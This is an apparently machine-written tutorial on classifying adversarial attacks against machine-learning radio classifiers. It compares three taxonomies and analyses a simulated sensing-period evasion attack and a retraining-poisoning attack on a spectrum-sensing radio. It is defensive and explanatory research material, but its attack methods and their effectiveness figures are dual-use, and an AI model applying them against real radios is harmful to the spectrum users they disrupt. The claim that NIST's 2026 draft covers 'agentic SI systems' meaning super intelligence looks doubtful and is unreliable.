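# Classifying Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning in Wireless Systems: Attack Type, Goal and Attacker Knowledge

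## How trained models are used in radios and how they can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning studies how trained models can be attacked and defended. Researchers developed most of its methods on images and text and later applied them to radio, where trained models help receivers recognise signals, find free spectrum and identify devices. A receiver takes in whatever reaches its antenna, so an attacker with a transmitter in range can influence the model's input and cause errors. An attacker can also listen to a system to learn how its model behaves, or corrupt the model's training data.

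### From a radio wave to a label

Modulation is the way a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave, and modulation classification means identifying the scheme from the received signal alone. A receiver that does not know the scheme in advance must identify it before it can recover the data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* that network operators can also use modulation classification to trace interference to its source. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, describe it as a core technology for spectrum monitoring.

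*Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that chooses among four modulation schemes. Each setting of the wave is called a symbol. BPSK (binary phase-shift keying) switches the wave between two phases and carries one bit per symbol. QPSK (quadrature phase-shift keying) uses four phases and carries two bits per symbol. 16QAM and 64QAM (quadrature amplitude modulation) vary both amplitude and phase, with 16 and 64 combinations that carry four and six bits per symbol.

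The classifier's input is a list of I/Q samples. At regular intervals, the receiver compares the incoming wave with a cosine and a sine at the carrier frequency and records a number for each, I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature). These two numbers determine the signal's amplitude and phase at that instant. For example, if I = 1 and Q = 1, the amplitude is √2 and the phase is 45 degrees. Engineers often write the pair as a complex number, I + jQ.

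O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, cut the stream of samples into windows of 128 and fed each window to a neural network as a 2 × 128 grid, with one row for I and one for Q. At about a million samples per second, a window lasts about 128 microseconds and holds between 8 and 16 symbols. The network learned its own features from the raw samples, whereas the classifiers in wide use at the time relied on statistics designed by experts.

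Such a network is a function f(r; θ), where r is the received window and θ is the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. If the scores for a window are 0.04 for BPSK, 0.85 for QPSK, 0.08 for 16QAM and 0.03 for 64QAM, the label is QPSK. To change the label, an attacker only has to alter the samples until another score is the highest. Even without an attacker, all eight networks that Huang and colleagues compared sometimes confused 16QAM with 64QAM, because some of the amplitude and phase combinations of the two schemes overlap.

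Other tasks have the same structure with different labels. In spectrum sensing, a radio measures a channel to decide whether it is free. *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2021) describes the US Citizens Broadband Radio Service band at 3550 to 3700 MHz, which commercial systems may use only while no radar is active in it. Sensors with a trained classifier monitor the band for radar, and a 5G base station must vacate the channel when they detect it. Missing a radar signal leads to interference, while a false detection leaves a free channel unused.

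Device fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by its hardware. Small manufacturing differences in oscillators, mixers and amplifiers distort the waveform slightly without disturbing communication. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system that distinguishes ten transmitters using LoRa, a radio standard for small connected devices. A network can use such a system to authenticate devices.

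### Training and operation

Engineers build a classifier in one stage and use it in another, and an attacker can interfere with either. In training they collect examples with known labels and adjust θ until the network's outputs match those labels. A loss function measures the mismatch. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ y_k log ŷ_k

The sum runs over the classes k. The score for class k is ŷ_k, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's score. If a QPSK window gets a QPSK score of 0.85, the loss is −ln 0.85, or about 0.16. If the score is only 0.10, the loss is 2.30. Training adjusts θ to minimize the total loss over all the training examples.

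During operation, the model's parameters θ stay fixed and only the input varies. An attacker can use the same loss function used in training to search for a change to the input that raises the loss. An attack on training instead tampers with the examples or their labels, and its effect remains in θ after the attacker stops transmitting. Some systems retrain on signals they receive in the field, which exposes the training stage to anyone in radio range.

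### The received signal

When an attacker transmits at the same time as the legitimate transmitter, the two signals add up at the receiver's antenna:

r = h_s x + h_a d + n

- r is the received signal, the classifier's input.
- x is the signal that the legitimate transmitter sends.
- d is the perturbation, the signal that the attacker sends.
- n is the noise at the receiver.
- h_s is the channel gain from the legitimate transmitter to the receiver.
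- h_a is the channel gain from the attacker to the receiver.

A channel gain is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the change in amplitude along the path, and its angle gives the change in phase. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) allows a separate gain for every sample in the window and limits the total power of d.

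The gain h_a multiplies the perturbation, so it should describe the path from the attacker to the receiver, as Kim and colleagues define it. Adesina and colleagues mistakenly define it as the gain from the transmitter to the attacker, which affects what the attacker can overhear.

If h_a has a magnitude of 0.5 and an angle of 180 degrees, the perturbation arrives with half its amplitude, hence a quarter of its power, and with its sign reversed, so it is subtracted from each sample instead of added. Kim and colleagues found that perturbations designed without accounting for the channel failed to fool a modulation classifier when the attacker's power was limited.

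### Power ratios

Engineers compare powers in decibels (dB). The ratio of a power P1 to a power P2 in decibels is 10 log10(P1/P2). Equal powers give 0 dB, a tenfold ratio gives 10 dB and a ratio of one tenth gives −10 dB. Doubling a power adds about 3 dB.

Write P_s for the power of the legitimate signal as it arrives (h_s x), P_d for the power of the perturbation as it arrives (h_a d) and P_n for the power of the noise. Three ratios then describe the situation at the receiver:

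- signal-to-noise ratio: SNR = P_s / P_n
- perturbation-to-signal ratio: PSR = P_d / P_s
- perturbation-to-noise ratio: PNR = P_d / P_n

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, proposed PSR and PNR as measures for radio attacks. They also gave the relation PNR = PSR × SNR, or PNR = PSR + SNR in decibels.

If the SNR is 10 dB and the PSR is −10 dB, the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and the perturbation has one tenth the power of the signal. The perturbation and the noise therefore have equal power, so the PNR is 0 dB.

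| SNR | PSR | PNR | Power of the perturbation relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | −10 dB | 0 dB | equal |
| 20 dB | −10 dB | 10 dB | ten times |
| 10 dB | −20 dB | −10 dB | one tenth |

Sadeghi and Larsson count a perturbation as nearly imperceptible when its PNR is at most 0 dB. By that standard, a PSR of −10 dB is nearly imperceptible at an SNR of 10 dB but conspicuous at 20 dB, so the PSR alone is a poor guide to whether a receiver could notice the attack.

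All three ratios refer to power at the receiver. If the path from the attacker reduces the signal's amplitude to a tenth, it reduces the power to a hundredth, so the attacker must transmit 20 dB more power than is required at the receiver.

Some studies instead limit the perturbation by ε, the largest change allowed to any single I or Q value. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, test values of ε up to 0.2. This limits the perturbation's power to 2ε² per sample, which is 0.08 when ε is 0.2. Converting that limit to a PSR requires the signal's average power. If the average power is 1, the PSR is at most −11 dB.

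### The dataset behind many of the experiments

Many studies of attacks on modulation classifiers use the public dataset RML2016.10a. O'Shea and West (2016) generated it with open-source radio software, as they explain in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*. They modulated a podcast episode for the analogue schemes and the works of Shakespeare for the digital ones, then used a simulated channel to add clock drift, fading and noise. They scaled every window of 128 samples to the same energy to remove features that were only artefacts of the simulation.

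The dataset has 220,000 windows, with 1,000 for each of 11 schemes at each of 20 SNR levels, from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. Eight of the schemes are digital, including BPSK, QPSK, 16QAM and 64QAM. Huang and colleagues reached a best accuracy of 91.59% on the dataset, at an SNR of 12 dB. Even at that accuracy, the network mislabelled about one window in twelve with no attacker present, so only errors above that rate should be attributed to an attack.

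DeepSig, which hosts the dataset, now offers its early datasets for historical and educational use and advises researchers to make new ones from real data. Researchers still use RML2016.10a. For example, *HFEMCNet* (2026), which proposes a compact modulation classifier, includes it among three widely used benchmarks. In *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (2020), Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues warned that the supply of datasets was steering research, with much more work on modulation recognition than on other signal classification tasks. Evidence about attacks on "wireless classifiers" may therefore cover only modulation recognition.

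### How radio differs from image classification

Someone attacking an image classifier can often edit the pixels of a file, submit it to an online service and read the returned label. In their article on 5G, Sagduyu and colleagues explain why a radio attacker usually can't do any of this.

The attacker can change the model's input only by adding a transmission to those already in the air, and the channel alters that transmission on its way to the receiver. Kim and colleagues assume that the added perturbation arrives in sync with the legitimate signal, but a real attacker would have to arrange that timing.

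Querying the model is usually impossible as well, because its labels stay inside the victim's system. An attacker near a spectrum-sensing radio has to guess the label from whether the radio transmits after sensing the channel. Ma and colleagues doubt that an earlier attack on device fingerprinting is practical, because it relied on queries and a victim has no reason to answer them.

The attacker and the victim record different I/Q samples of the same transmission because their antennas are in different places, with different channels and interference, and their receivers have different hardware. An attacker who trains an imitation of the victim's model has to use inputs that the victim never received and labels that are partly guesswork.

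Radio does give the attacker one advantage in that a single omnidirectional transmission reaches many receivers at once, although the perturbation arrives at each through a different channel.

These restrictions apply to an attacker who works over the air. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic consider another route through Open RAN, an approach to mobile networks that combines components from several vendors. Such networks may pass I/Q data between components or store it at the network's edge. Someone with access to those links or that storage could change the samples directly, in which case the gain h_a no longer matters.

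Many experiments give the attacker this direct access even when the threat being studied is a radio transmission. Sadeghi and Larsson added perturbations straight to the classifier's input in 2018. Ma and colleagues did the same in 2025 and stated that this was a worst case. Liu and colleagues also perturb the input directly, although they motivate their work with attacks in open radio spectrum.

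Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, tested how much this assumption favours the attacker. They used five model architectures and four public datasets to study models that recognise people's activities or identities from how their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. When they restricted the perturbations to ones that fit the signal's physical structure, the attacks succeeded far less often. They concluded that unrestricted attacks on the model's input substantially overestimate the danger over the air. The size of the drop may well differ for modulation classifiers, but the result is consistent with the failures that Kim and colleagues observed when an attacker ignored the channel.

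### Three questions about an attack

Researchers sort attacks on these systems by type, goal and knowledge.

An attacker may learn about the model, fool it in operation or corrupt its training. A defender needs to know which in order to decide whether to protect the radio's observable behaviour, its incoming signals or its training data.

An attacker may want any error or one specific error, and a defender should choose what to measure accordingly, because a classifier with high overall accuracy can still make the one mistake that matters, such as labelling a radar signal as an empty channel.

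An attack's success depends partly on how much the attacker knows about the model, the signal and the channel. A success rate measured with full knowledge is a worst case, so a defender who uses it to predict what an outsider could do will overestimate the risk.

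## Settle what the category names mean

Researchers use the same name for different kinds of attack. Adesina and colleagues use "inference attack" to mean learning how a model behaves. *The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum* (Usama, Qadir and colleagues, 2019), which is about models that help manage communication networks, uses it to mean changing a model's input so that the model decides wrongly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "membership inference" to mean finding out whether a particular record was in the training data.

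"Exploratory", "targeted" and "black-box" have the same problem, so anyone who classifies an attack with these words has to define them or name the scheme they come from.

### The original scheme

Marco Barreno and co-authors published a first version of their scheme in 2006 and a fuller one four years later. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, had spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind, which sort inputs into two classes, harmful and benign. A false negative is a harmful input that the model accepts as benign, and a false positive is a benign input that it rejects as harmful. The scheme has three axes:

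- Influence: a causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits the errors of the finished model.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, while an availability attack denies service, usually by getting benign inputs rejected.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a wide class of inputs.

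An attacker's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the others, so two options on each of the three axes give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. Barreno and colleagues wrote "at least eight" and described each axis, especially specificity, as a spectrum.

Their spam examples show how the axes combine. Suppose a spammer wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" to people whose filter retrains on incoming mail. The spammer first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" These use the same words as the pitch, so a filter that only checks which words appear learns to accept it. This attack is causative because it works through training, and it violates integrity because spam gets through. It is targeted if the spammer has one pitch to deliver, and indiscriminate if any of many variants would do. A spammer who disguises the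 suspicious words and never touches the training data carries out an exploratory integrity attack.

As an example of an exploratory availability attack, Barreno and colleagues described a spammer who forges the victim's address as the sender. The victim's inbox then fills with bounced messages and angry replies, even if the filter makes no mistakes. They found few such attacks on the learning part of a system and suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but can't influence training has easier ways to do it.

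*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), written by three of the four original authors with new colleagues, restated the scheme a year later. (The 2026 comparison of modulation classifiers also has a first author named Huang but is a separate work.) The 2011 paper added privacy as a third kind of security violation, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the model. It also redefined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both false positives and false negatives, that the system becomes useless. With three violations, the grid has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 cells, though some of them describe no sensible attack.

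### The game between attacker and defender

Both papers also describe an attack as a game, which makes the axes more precise. Write H for the defender's learning procedure, f for the model it produces, and A_train and A_eval for the attacker's procedures for influencing the training data and the later inputs. The game then runs as follows:

1. The defender chooses H.
2. The attacker chooses A_eval and, in a causative attack, also A_train.
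3. The defender applies H to the training data, which A_train may have contaminated, and obtains f.
4. A_eval produces the inputs on which f must decide. It can draw on whatever the attacker knows about f and the training data.
5. The players add up the cost, Σ C(x, f(x), y), over all these inputs.

In the last step, x is an input, f(x) is the model's decision, y is the correct label and C is the defender's loss from that decision. In the simplest version, the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

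The influence axis determines whether A_train is part of the game, and the other two axes determine the shape of C. Suppose a filter under attack handles 1,000 messages, accepts 30 spam messages and blocks 5 legitimate ones. If C assigns 1 to each error the attacker wants and 0 to every other error, the total is 30 for an integrity attack and 5 for an availability attack. If the attacker cares about only one spam message, the total is 1 if the filter accepts it and 0 if the filter blocks it. The filter's overall error rate is 3.5% in every case, so it is a poor measure of whether the attacker succeeded.

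The scheme has no axis for the attacker's knowledge, which enters the game only through A_eval. This procedure may use complete information about f and the training data, or very little. Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data. They preferred to overestimate the attacker, in keeping with Kerckhoffs' principle that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. They treated probing, their term for querying the model to gain information, as optional.

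### The wireless scheme

Adesina and colleagues keep "influence" as the heading for the type of attack but list four types under it:

- An exploratory attack learns how the model works, typically by training a surrogate model that imitates it.
- An evasion attack manipulates the input of the trained model.
- A causative attack manipulates training, for example with false training data.
- A Trojan attack plants a trigger in the training data and activates it during operation.

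These types overlap, unlike the two options on the original influence axis. Adesina and colleagues describe a Trojan attack as a combination of a causative and an evasion attack, and an exploratory attack as usually preparation for another attack. Their table of earlier wireless research lists 19 papers under evasion, 12 under exploratory attacks and 3 under causative attacks, and all 3 causative papers are also listed under both other types. One operation against a radio may therefore need several labels, one for each step.

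The wireless scheme divides attacks by goal into targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and non-targeted attacks, where any wrong label will do. It also divides them by the attacker's knowledge into white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks. White-box knowledge includes the classifier's input and, for an attack over the air, the channel from the attacker to the receiver.

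The scheme has no equivalent of the security violation axis. This suits modulation classification, where no class is inherently harmful, but it means the attack categories don't show what damage an error does. For example, a missed radar signal and a false detection both count as wrong labels, though their consequences differ.

### NIST's terms

Vassilev and colleagues aim to unify the terminology across fields. They treat predictive and generative AI separately, and a modulation classifier is predictive. They classify attacks on predictive systems by stage (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

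An attacker's goal can be an availability breakdown, an integrity violation or a privacy compromise. These names match those of Huang and colleagues, but the definitions no longer depend on false positives and false negatives. An integrity violation makes a system work against its purpose and produce the predictions the attacker wants, so the definition also applies to a classifier with eleven classes. Privacy covers secrets of both the model and the training data, and corresponds to what is called confidentiality in traditional computer security.

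Capabilities are what the attacker can do, not what the attacker knows. The report lists six: control of training data, control of the model's parameters, control of test inputs, control of source code, query access, and a "label limit". The label limit applies when the attacker can insert training samples but can't choose their labels. A backdoor attack, NIST's name for a Trojan attack, normally needs control of both training data and test inputs.

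Each attack class also has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the page of Vassilev and colleagues' report that lists these identifiers, so citing the class name as well is safer.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), the successor to the 2025 edition, was released as a first public draft on November 9, 2026, and is open for comment until December 18. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on "agentic SI systems", where SI stands for super intelligence. It still classifies attacks by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. For a radio classifier, the 2025 edition is the better one to cite because it is final and has a full taxonomy for predictive systems.

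### "Exploratory": leaving training alone or learning about the model

Barreno and colleagues classify any attack that does not interfere with training as exploratory. This includes disguising suspicious words in spam, even if the spammer never tries to find out how the filter works. Adesina and colleagues would call the same attack evasion and use "exploratory" only for attempts to find out how a model works.

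Both meanings appear in the 2011 paper. In their list of categories, Huang and colleagues define exploratory attacks as using techniques such as probing "to discover information" about the model or its training data. On the next page, they say that spammers' tricks against working filters, such as disguising spam and padding it with innocent words, tend to be exploratory integrity attacks.

Usage in wireless research isn't entirely consistent either. When Adesina and colleagues compare attacks with random jamming, they describe an "exploratory attack" that jams the channel in chosen time slots, but by their own definition only the learning that precedes the jamming is exploratory.

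A claim that a system resists exploratory attacks covers its behaviour on manipulated inputs in the original sense, but only how much an observer can learn in the wireless sense. A system that reveals almost nothing may still be easy to fool. The wireless sense is more useful for radio because limiting what an observer learns and resisting manipulated inputs need different defences.

NIST classifies learning about a model as "model extraction", a privacy compromise. The term fits radio imperfectly because NIST associates it with query access, and an eavesdropper who infers a radio's decisions from its transmissions sends no queries. None of NIST's six attacker capabilities covers such an eavesdropper, so a classification in NIST's terms should also state what the attacker can overhear.

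### "Targeted": a chosen input or a chosen output

In the original scheme, a targeted attack singles out an input. Huang and colleagues describe an indiscriminate and a targeted attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word of an email. In the indiscriminate attack, the attacker sends messages containing a whole dictionary. After training on them, the filter scores every word in the dictionary as more spam-like and blocks legitimate mail of all kinds. In the targeted attack, the attacker guesses the words of one expected email, such as a customer's order to a competitor, and sends messages containing them. The filter then tends to block that email.

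The wrong output is the same in both versions, because a two-class system can only misclassify a legitimate email as spam. (SpamBayes also has a label for messages it is unsure of.) The choice between integrity and availability already determines the direction of the error, so the original scheme needed no separate term for a chosen output. Barreno and colleagues limited their analysis to two classes and noted that extending it to more was not straightforward.

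With more classes, the attacker can choose among several wrong outputs. Adesina and colleagues express this in symbols. If f is the classifier, x the input, d the perturbation and y the correct label, a non-targeted attack seeks

f(x + d) ≠ y

and a targeted attack seeks

f(x + d) = y′

where y′ is a wrong label that the attacker has chosen in advance. (The formulas leave out the channel and the noise.) Usama and colleagues define the terms in the same way, as do Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, who study attacks on intrusion detectors for connected devices.

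NIST still uses the older meaning of "targeted" in "targeted poisoning", which means corrupting the training data so that the model gets a few chosen samples wrong. A reader who knows only the newer meaning would expect the attacker to choose the label the model outputs.

An attacker can choose which signals the model misclassifies, what it misclassifies them as, both or neither. An attack meant to get one particular transmitter's signals misclassified as anything else is targeted in the older sense and non-targeted in the newer one. A description of an attack is clearest when it states both choices.

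### "Black-box": no access, queries or partial access

Adesina and colleagues say that a black-box attacker has no knowledge of the trained model and no access to it. But they also say that this attacker tries to deduce information from the results the model returns, which requires some access, and few radio attackers have it.

Usama and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one with partial access or none, and divide black-box attacks into two types. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits inputs as an ordinary user and collects the outputs. In a zero-query attack, the attacker has no access to the deployed model and only a few samples. The term "partial access" is confusing because other researchers would call much of what it suggests gray-box.

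Recent work still uses "black-box" ambiguously. Debicha and colleagues describe black-box attacks as relying solely on a model's inputs and outputs, but in their experiment, also labelled black-box, the attacker never queries the victim's model. The attacker instead sets up a similar network, trains a substitute model on that network's traffic and relies on transferability.

NIST distinguishes an attacker's knowledge from its capability, which removes most of the ambiguity in the term "black-box". Vassilev and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one with minimal or no knowledge of the system, with or without query access. The two cases can then be described clearly as "black-box with query access" and "black-box without query access". Their attack success rates aren't comparable, and only the case without queries resembles the usual position of an over-the-air attacker.

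The term "gray-box" is even looser. Vassilev and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and for one who knows both but not the training data. Adesina and colleagues use it for an attacker who has only an estimate of the channel or knows its statistics. They cite a wireless paper for this example, but their own table lists that paper under white-box and black-box, not gray-box. Because "gray-box" means only that the attacker lacks some information, a description of the attack should specify what is missing.

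### A translation table

The table lists the nearest equivalents. Where an entry reads "no term", the scheme has no category for the distinction.

| What the attacker does or knows | Barreno and colleagues, Huang and colleagues | Adesina and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns how the model behaves | exploratory; also privacy if confidential information leaks | exploratory, or inference | model extraction, a privacy compromise |
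| Changes the input of the trained model | exploratory | evasion | evasion, at deployment |
| Corrupts the training data | causative | causative, or poisoning | data poisoning, at training |
| Plants a trigger and uses it later | causative | Trojan, or backdoor | backdoor poisoning |
| Chooses which inputs go wrong | targeted | no term | targeted poisoning, if done through training |
| Chooses the wrong output | no term beyond integrity or availability | targeted | part of an integrity violation |
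| Knows everything about the model | no term | white-box, if the input and channel are also known | white-box |
| Knows part of it | no term | gray-box | gray-box |
| Knows nothing, but can query the model | probing | black-box | black-box, with query access |
| Knows nothing and can't query the model | no term | black-box | black-box, without query access |

### One attack under all three schemes

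Adesina and colleagues illustrate a targeted attack with a 16QAM signal that the classifier labels as 64QAM. To classify the example fully, suppose the attacker wants the trained classifier to label every 16QAM signal as 64QAM and transmits a perturbation while the classifier is in operation. The attacker has a copy of the model and its training data but only an estimate of the channel to the receiver.

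| | Barreno and colleagues, Huang and colleagues | Adesina and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | exploratory | evasion | evasion, at deployment |
| Goal | indiscriminate; integrity or availability, depending on the system's purpose | targeted | integrity violation |
| Knowledge | no term | gray-box | white-box |

The attack is both indiscriminate and targeted, because the attacker accepts any 16QAM signal as the input but only one label as the output. If the attacker cared about only one specific 16QAM transmission, the attack would be targeted in both senses.

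The attack is also white-box or gray-box depending on the definition. It is white-box under NIST's definition because the attacker has full knowledge of the machine learning system, including its training data and architecture. Adesina and colleagues also require knowledge of the exact channel, which this attacker lacks, so they would class it as gray-box. Calling the attack "white-box" in NIST's sense could lead a wireless engineer to think the attacker had a perfect channel measurement in the experiment.

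The original scheme leaves the security violation open because neither 16QAM nor 64QAM is harmful in itself. If a receiver uses the label to decode a legitimate signal, the wrong label prevents it from recovering the data, which is closest to an availability violation. If a spectrum monitor is looking for an unauthorised 16QAM transmitter, the wrong label causes it to miss the transmitter, which is an integrity violation. The same perturbation and label can therefore be classified differently depending on how the system uses the label.

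An attacker could produce the same error by relabelling 16QAM examples as 64QAM in the training data, but that attack would be causative under the two older schemes and data poisoning under NIST's.

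## Identify the attack type: one spectrum-sensing radio attacked in three ways

The type of an attack depends on which of the model's data the attacker changes, and when:

- An attacker who changes none of it and only gathers information carries out an exploratory attack.
- An attacker who changes the inputs of a trained model during operation carries out an evasion attack.
- An attacker who changes the data used for training or retraining carries out a causative attack.

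A Trojan attack combines the last two. If an attack has several steps, the rule applies to each step separately.

The rule helps when an attack's name is misleading. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, describe their attack as a form of data poisoning, but their attacker alters the measurements a trained model uses to make decisions, so the attack is evasion. In their 5G article, Sagduyu and colleagues list spoofing separately from evasion because a spoofer generates a whole signal instead of adding to an existing one. They also note that spoofing serves the same purpose as evasion, and under the rule it counts as evasion. Jamming a data transmission so that the receiver can't decode it belongs to none of the three types, unless a model later learns from the outcome.

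*Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) simulated all three attack types against one radio. The attacker sends the same short signal in the evasion and causative attacks, which differ only in whether the radio uses the affected measurement to make a decision or to retrain its model.

### The radio and its classifier

The radio shares a single channel with a background transmitter whose schedule it doesn't know. Time is divided into slots, each with a short sensing period, then a longer data period and, if the data arrived, a brief acknowledgement (ACK) from the receiver.

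During the sensing period, the radio measures the power on the channel. It feeds its ten latest readings to a neural network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, which labels the slot idle or busy. The radio transmits only if the label is idle. Earlier readings help because the background transmitter, once it starts, keeps sending until its queue is empty, so busy slots come in runs.

The radio, its receiver, the attacker and the background transmitter are at the corners of a square with sides of 10 units. The radio, the attacker and the background transmitter each send at 1,000 times the noise power, and the average received power falls with the square of the distance. The background signal therefore reaches the radio at 1,000 / 10² = 10 times the noise power.

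A transmission succeeds if its power at the receiver is at least three times that of noise and interference combined. On an idle channel, the ratio averages 10, well above this threshold. On a busy channel, the background signal crosses the diagonal of the square and arrives at 1,000 / 200 = 5 times the noise power. This lowers the average ratio to 10 / (1 + 5), or about 1.7, so the transmission usually fails.

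Without an attack, the classifier was almost perfect. Of 500 slots, 96 were idle. The radio recognised all 96 and transmitted successfully in 95 of them. It also mistook two busy slots for idle ones, and both transmissions failed. Sagduyu and colleagues measured throughput as successful transmissions divided by idle slots, which was 95/96, or 98.96%. They measured success ratio as successful transmissions divided by all transmissions, which was 95/98, or 96.94%.

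### The exploratory attack: predicting acknowledgements

The attacker starts by listening for ACKs. It needs to detect them but not decode them, which is fairly easy because they are short, follow a data transmission and use robust coding. The gaps between ACKs are whole multiples of the slot length, so the attacker can also use them to work out the radio's timing.

The attacker can't query the radio's model, so it trains a surrogate with different inputs and labels. The inputs are power readings taken at the attacker's own position. The labels record only whether an ACK follows, because the attacker can't see whether the radio has classified a slot as idle or busy. An idle slot may get no ACK because the radio mistook it for busy or because a poor channel spoiled the transmission. The surrogate therefore predicts the combined result of the radio's decision, the channel and the receiver.

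The attacker collected 1,000 samples and trained the surrogate on half of them. The other 500 included 95 successful transmissions, of which the surrogate missed 4 (4.21%). It falsely predicted success in 8 of the remaining 405 slots (1.98%).

These low error rates don't establish that the surrogate resembles the radio's network. The radio's classifier was nearly always right, so an ACK followed almost every idle slot and almost no busy one. A surrogate that had learned only the background transmitter's transmission pattern would have had about the same error rates. Such a surrogate is good enough for deciding when to transmit, but it reveals little about which inputs the radio's network tends to misclassify.

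The surrogate's ten readings include one from the current slot, so a real attacker would have to take that reading, classify it and start transmitting before the radio finished sensing. The radio's network needed 0.31 milliseconds per decision on a small GPU board, and Sagduyu and colleagues reported a similar time for the attacker's network. The attack therefore requires a sensing period well over 0.31 milliseconds.

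### The evasion attack and its energy budget

When the surrogate predicts a successful transmission, the attacker transmits during the sensing period. The radio measures higher power, mistakes the idle channel for a busy one and doesn't transmit. Under this attack it used only 3 of the 96 idle slots, so its throughput fell to 3.13%. Its only other transmission was in a busy slot and failed, so 3 of its 4 transmissions succeeded. That 75% success ratio would look tolerable to an operator who didn't notice that the radio had almost stopped transmitting.

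Sagduyu and colleagues compared this with jamming the data period on a fixed energy budget. They assumed that sensing takes 10% of a slot and data 90%, ignoring the short ACK period. The budget was enough to transmit during every sensing period, which over 500 slots comes to 500 × 0.1 = 50 slot lengths. Jamming the data in one slot takes 0.9 slot lengths, so the same energy covers 55 slots (50 / 0.9, rounded down), or about one in nine. If all 55 hit transmissions that would have succeeded, 95 − 55 = 40 still get through, and the throughput is 40/96, or 41.67%.

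This comparison favours the jammer. Judging by the surrogate's test results, the evasion attacker transmits in about 99 of 500 slots (91 correct predictions and 8 false ones), which uses about a fifth of the budget. With that much energy, a jammer could hit 11 slots, leaving throughput at 87.5%.

Attacking the sensing period is advantageous mainly because the period is short. In an earlier simulation from *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi, 2018), a jammer with enough power to hit every predicted transmission cut the number of successful transmissions from 383 to 25. The 5G article by Sagduyu and colleagues repeats the energy comparison with simulated 5G and radar signals. An attacker with enough energy to jam the data in 20% of slots reduced throughput by 19.08%, while the same energy used on short pilot signals reduced it by 100%.

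### The causative attack: the same signal during retraining

If the radio collects new samples and retrains its network, the attacker can again transmit during sensing periods when it expects a success, but stop once retraining ends. The radio's later readings are clean, but its network remains damaged.

In the next 500 slots, 110 were idle. The retrained network recognised 89 of them, and 88 of the transmissions in those slots succeeded. It also labelled 69 busy slots as idle, and 8 of the transmissions in those slots still succeeded. The throughput was (88 + 8) / 110 = 87.27%.

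The throughput figure understates the attack. Before retraining, the radio transmitted over the background signal in 2 of 404 busy slots. Afterwards it did so in 69 of 390, or 18%. Throughput doesn't count this interference, and it includes the 8 transmissions that got through. The interference probably increased because the attacker had raised the power readings in slots whose correct label was idle, so the network learned that a high reading can mean an idle channel. If the background transmitter had been a radar with priority in the band, this interference would have been the more serious failure.

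Sagduyu and colleagues also combined the causative attack with each of the others:

| Attack | Throughput | Success ratio | Slots in which the radio transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 96.94% | 19.60% |
| Evasion | 3.13% | 75.00% | 0.80% |
| Jamming of data, within the budget | 41.67% | 40.82% | 19.60% |
| Causative | 87.27% | 60.76% | 31.60% |
| Causative, then evasion | 2.72% | 75.00% | 0.80% |
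| Causative, then jamming of data | 37.27% | 25.95% | 31.60% |

For the causative attack followed by jamming, the paper's text gives a throughput of 5.45%, but its table gives 37.27%. The table is right if the attacker's budget applies. Of the 96 transmissions that succeed after retraining, the attacker can jam 55, which leaves 41, and 41/110 is 37.27%. A throughput of 5.45% would mean that only 6 got through, so the attacker would have had to jam 90.

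The evasion attack had already removed almost all of the throughput, so adding the causative attack lowered it by less than half a percentage point. The causative attack is still attractive to an attacker because its damage continues without further transmissions.

The damage depends heavily on the setting. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) placed the nodes differently in a companion simulation, reported in *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*, so the background signal reached the radio at about 3 times the noise instead of 10. The same kind of attack on retraining cut throughput from 96.43% to 46.43%. Idle and busy readings are closer together at the lower power, which may have made the network easier to mislead.

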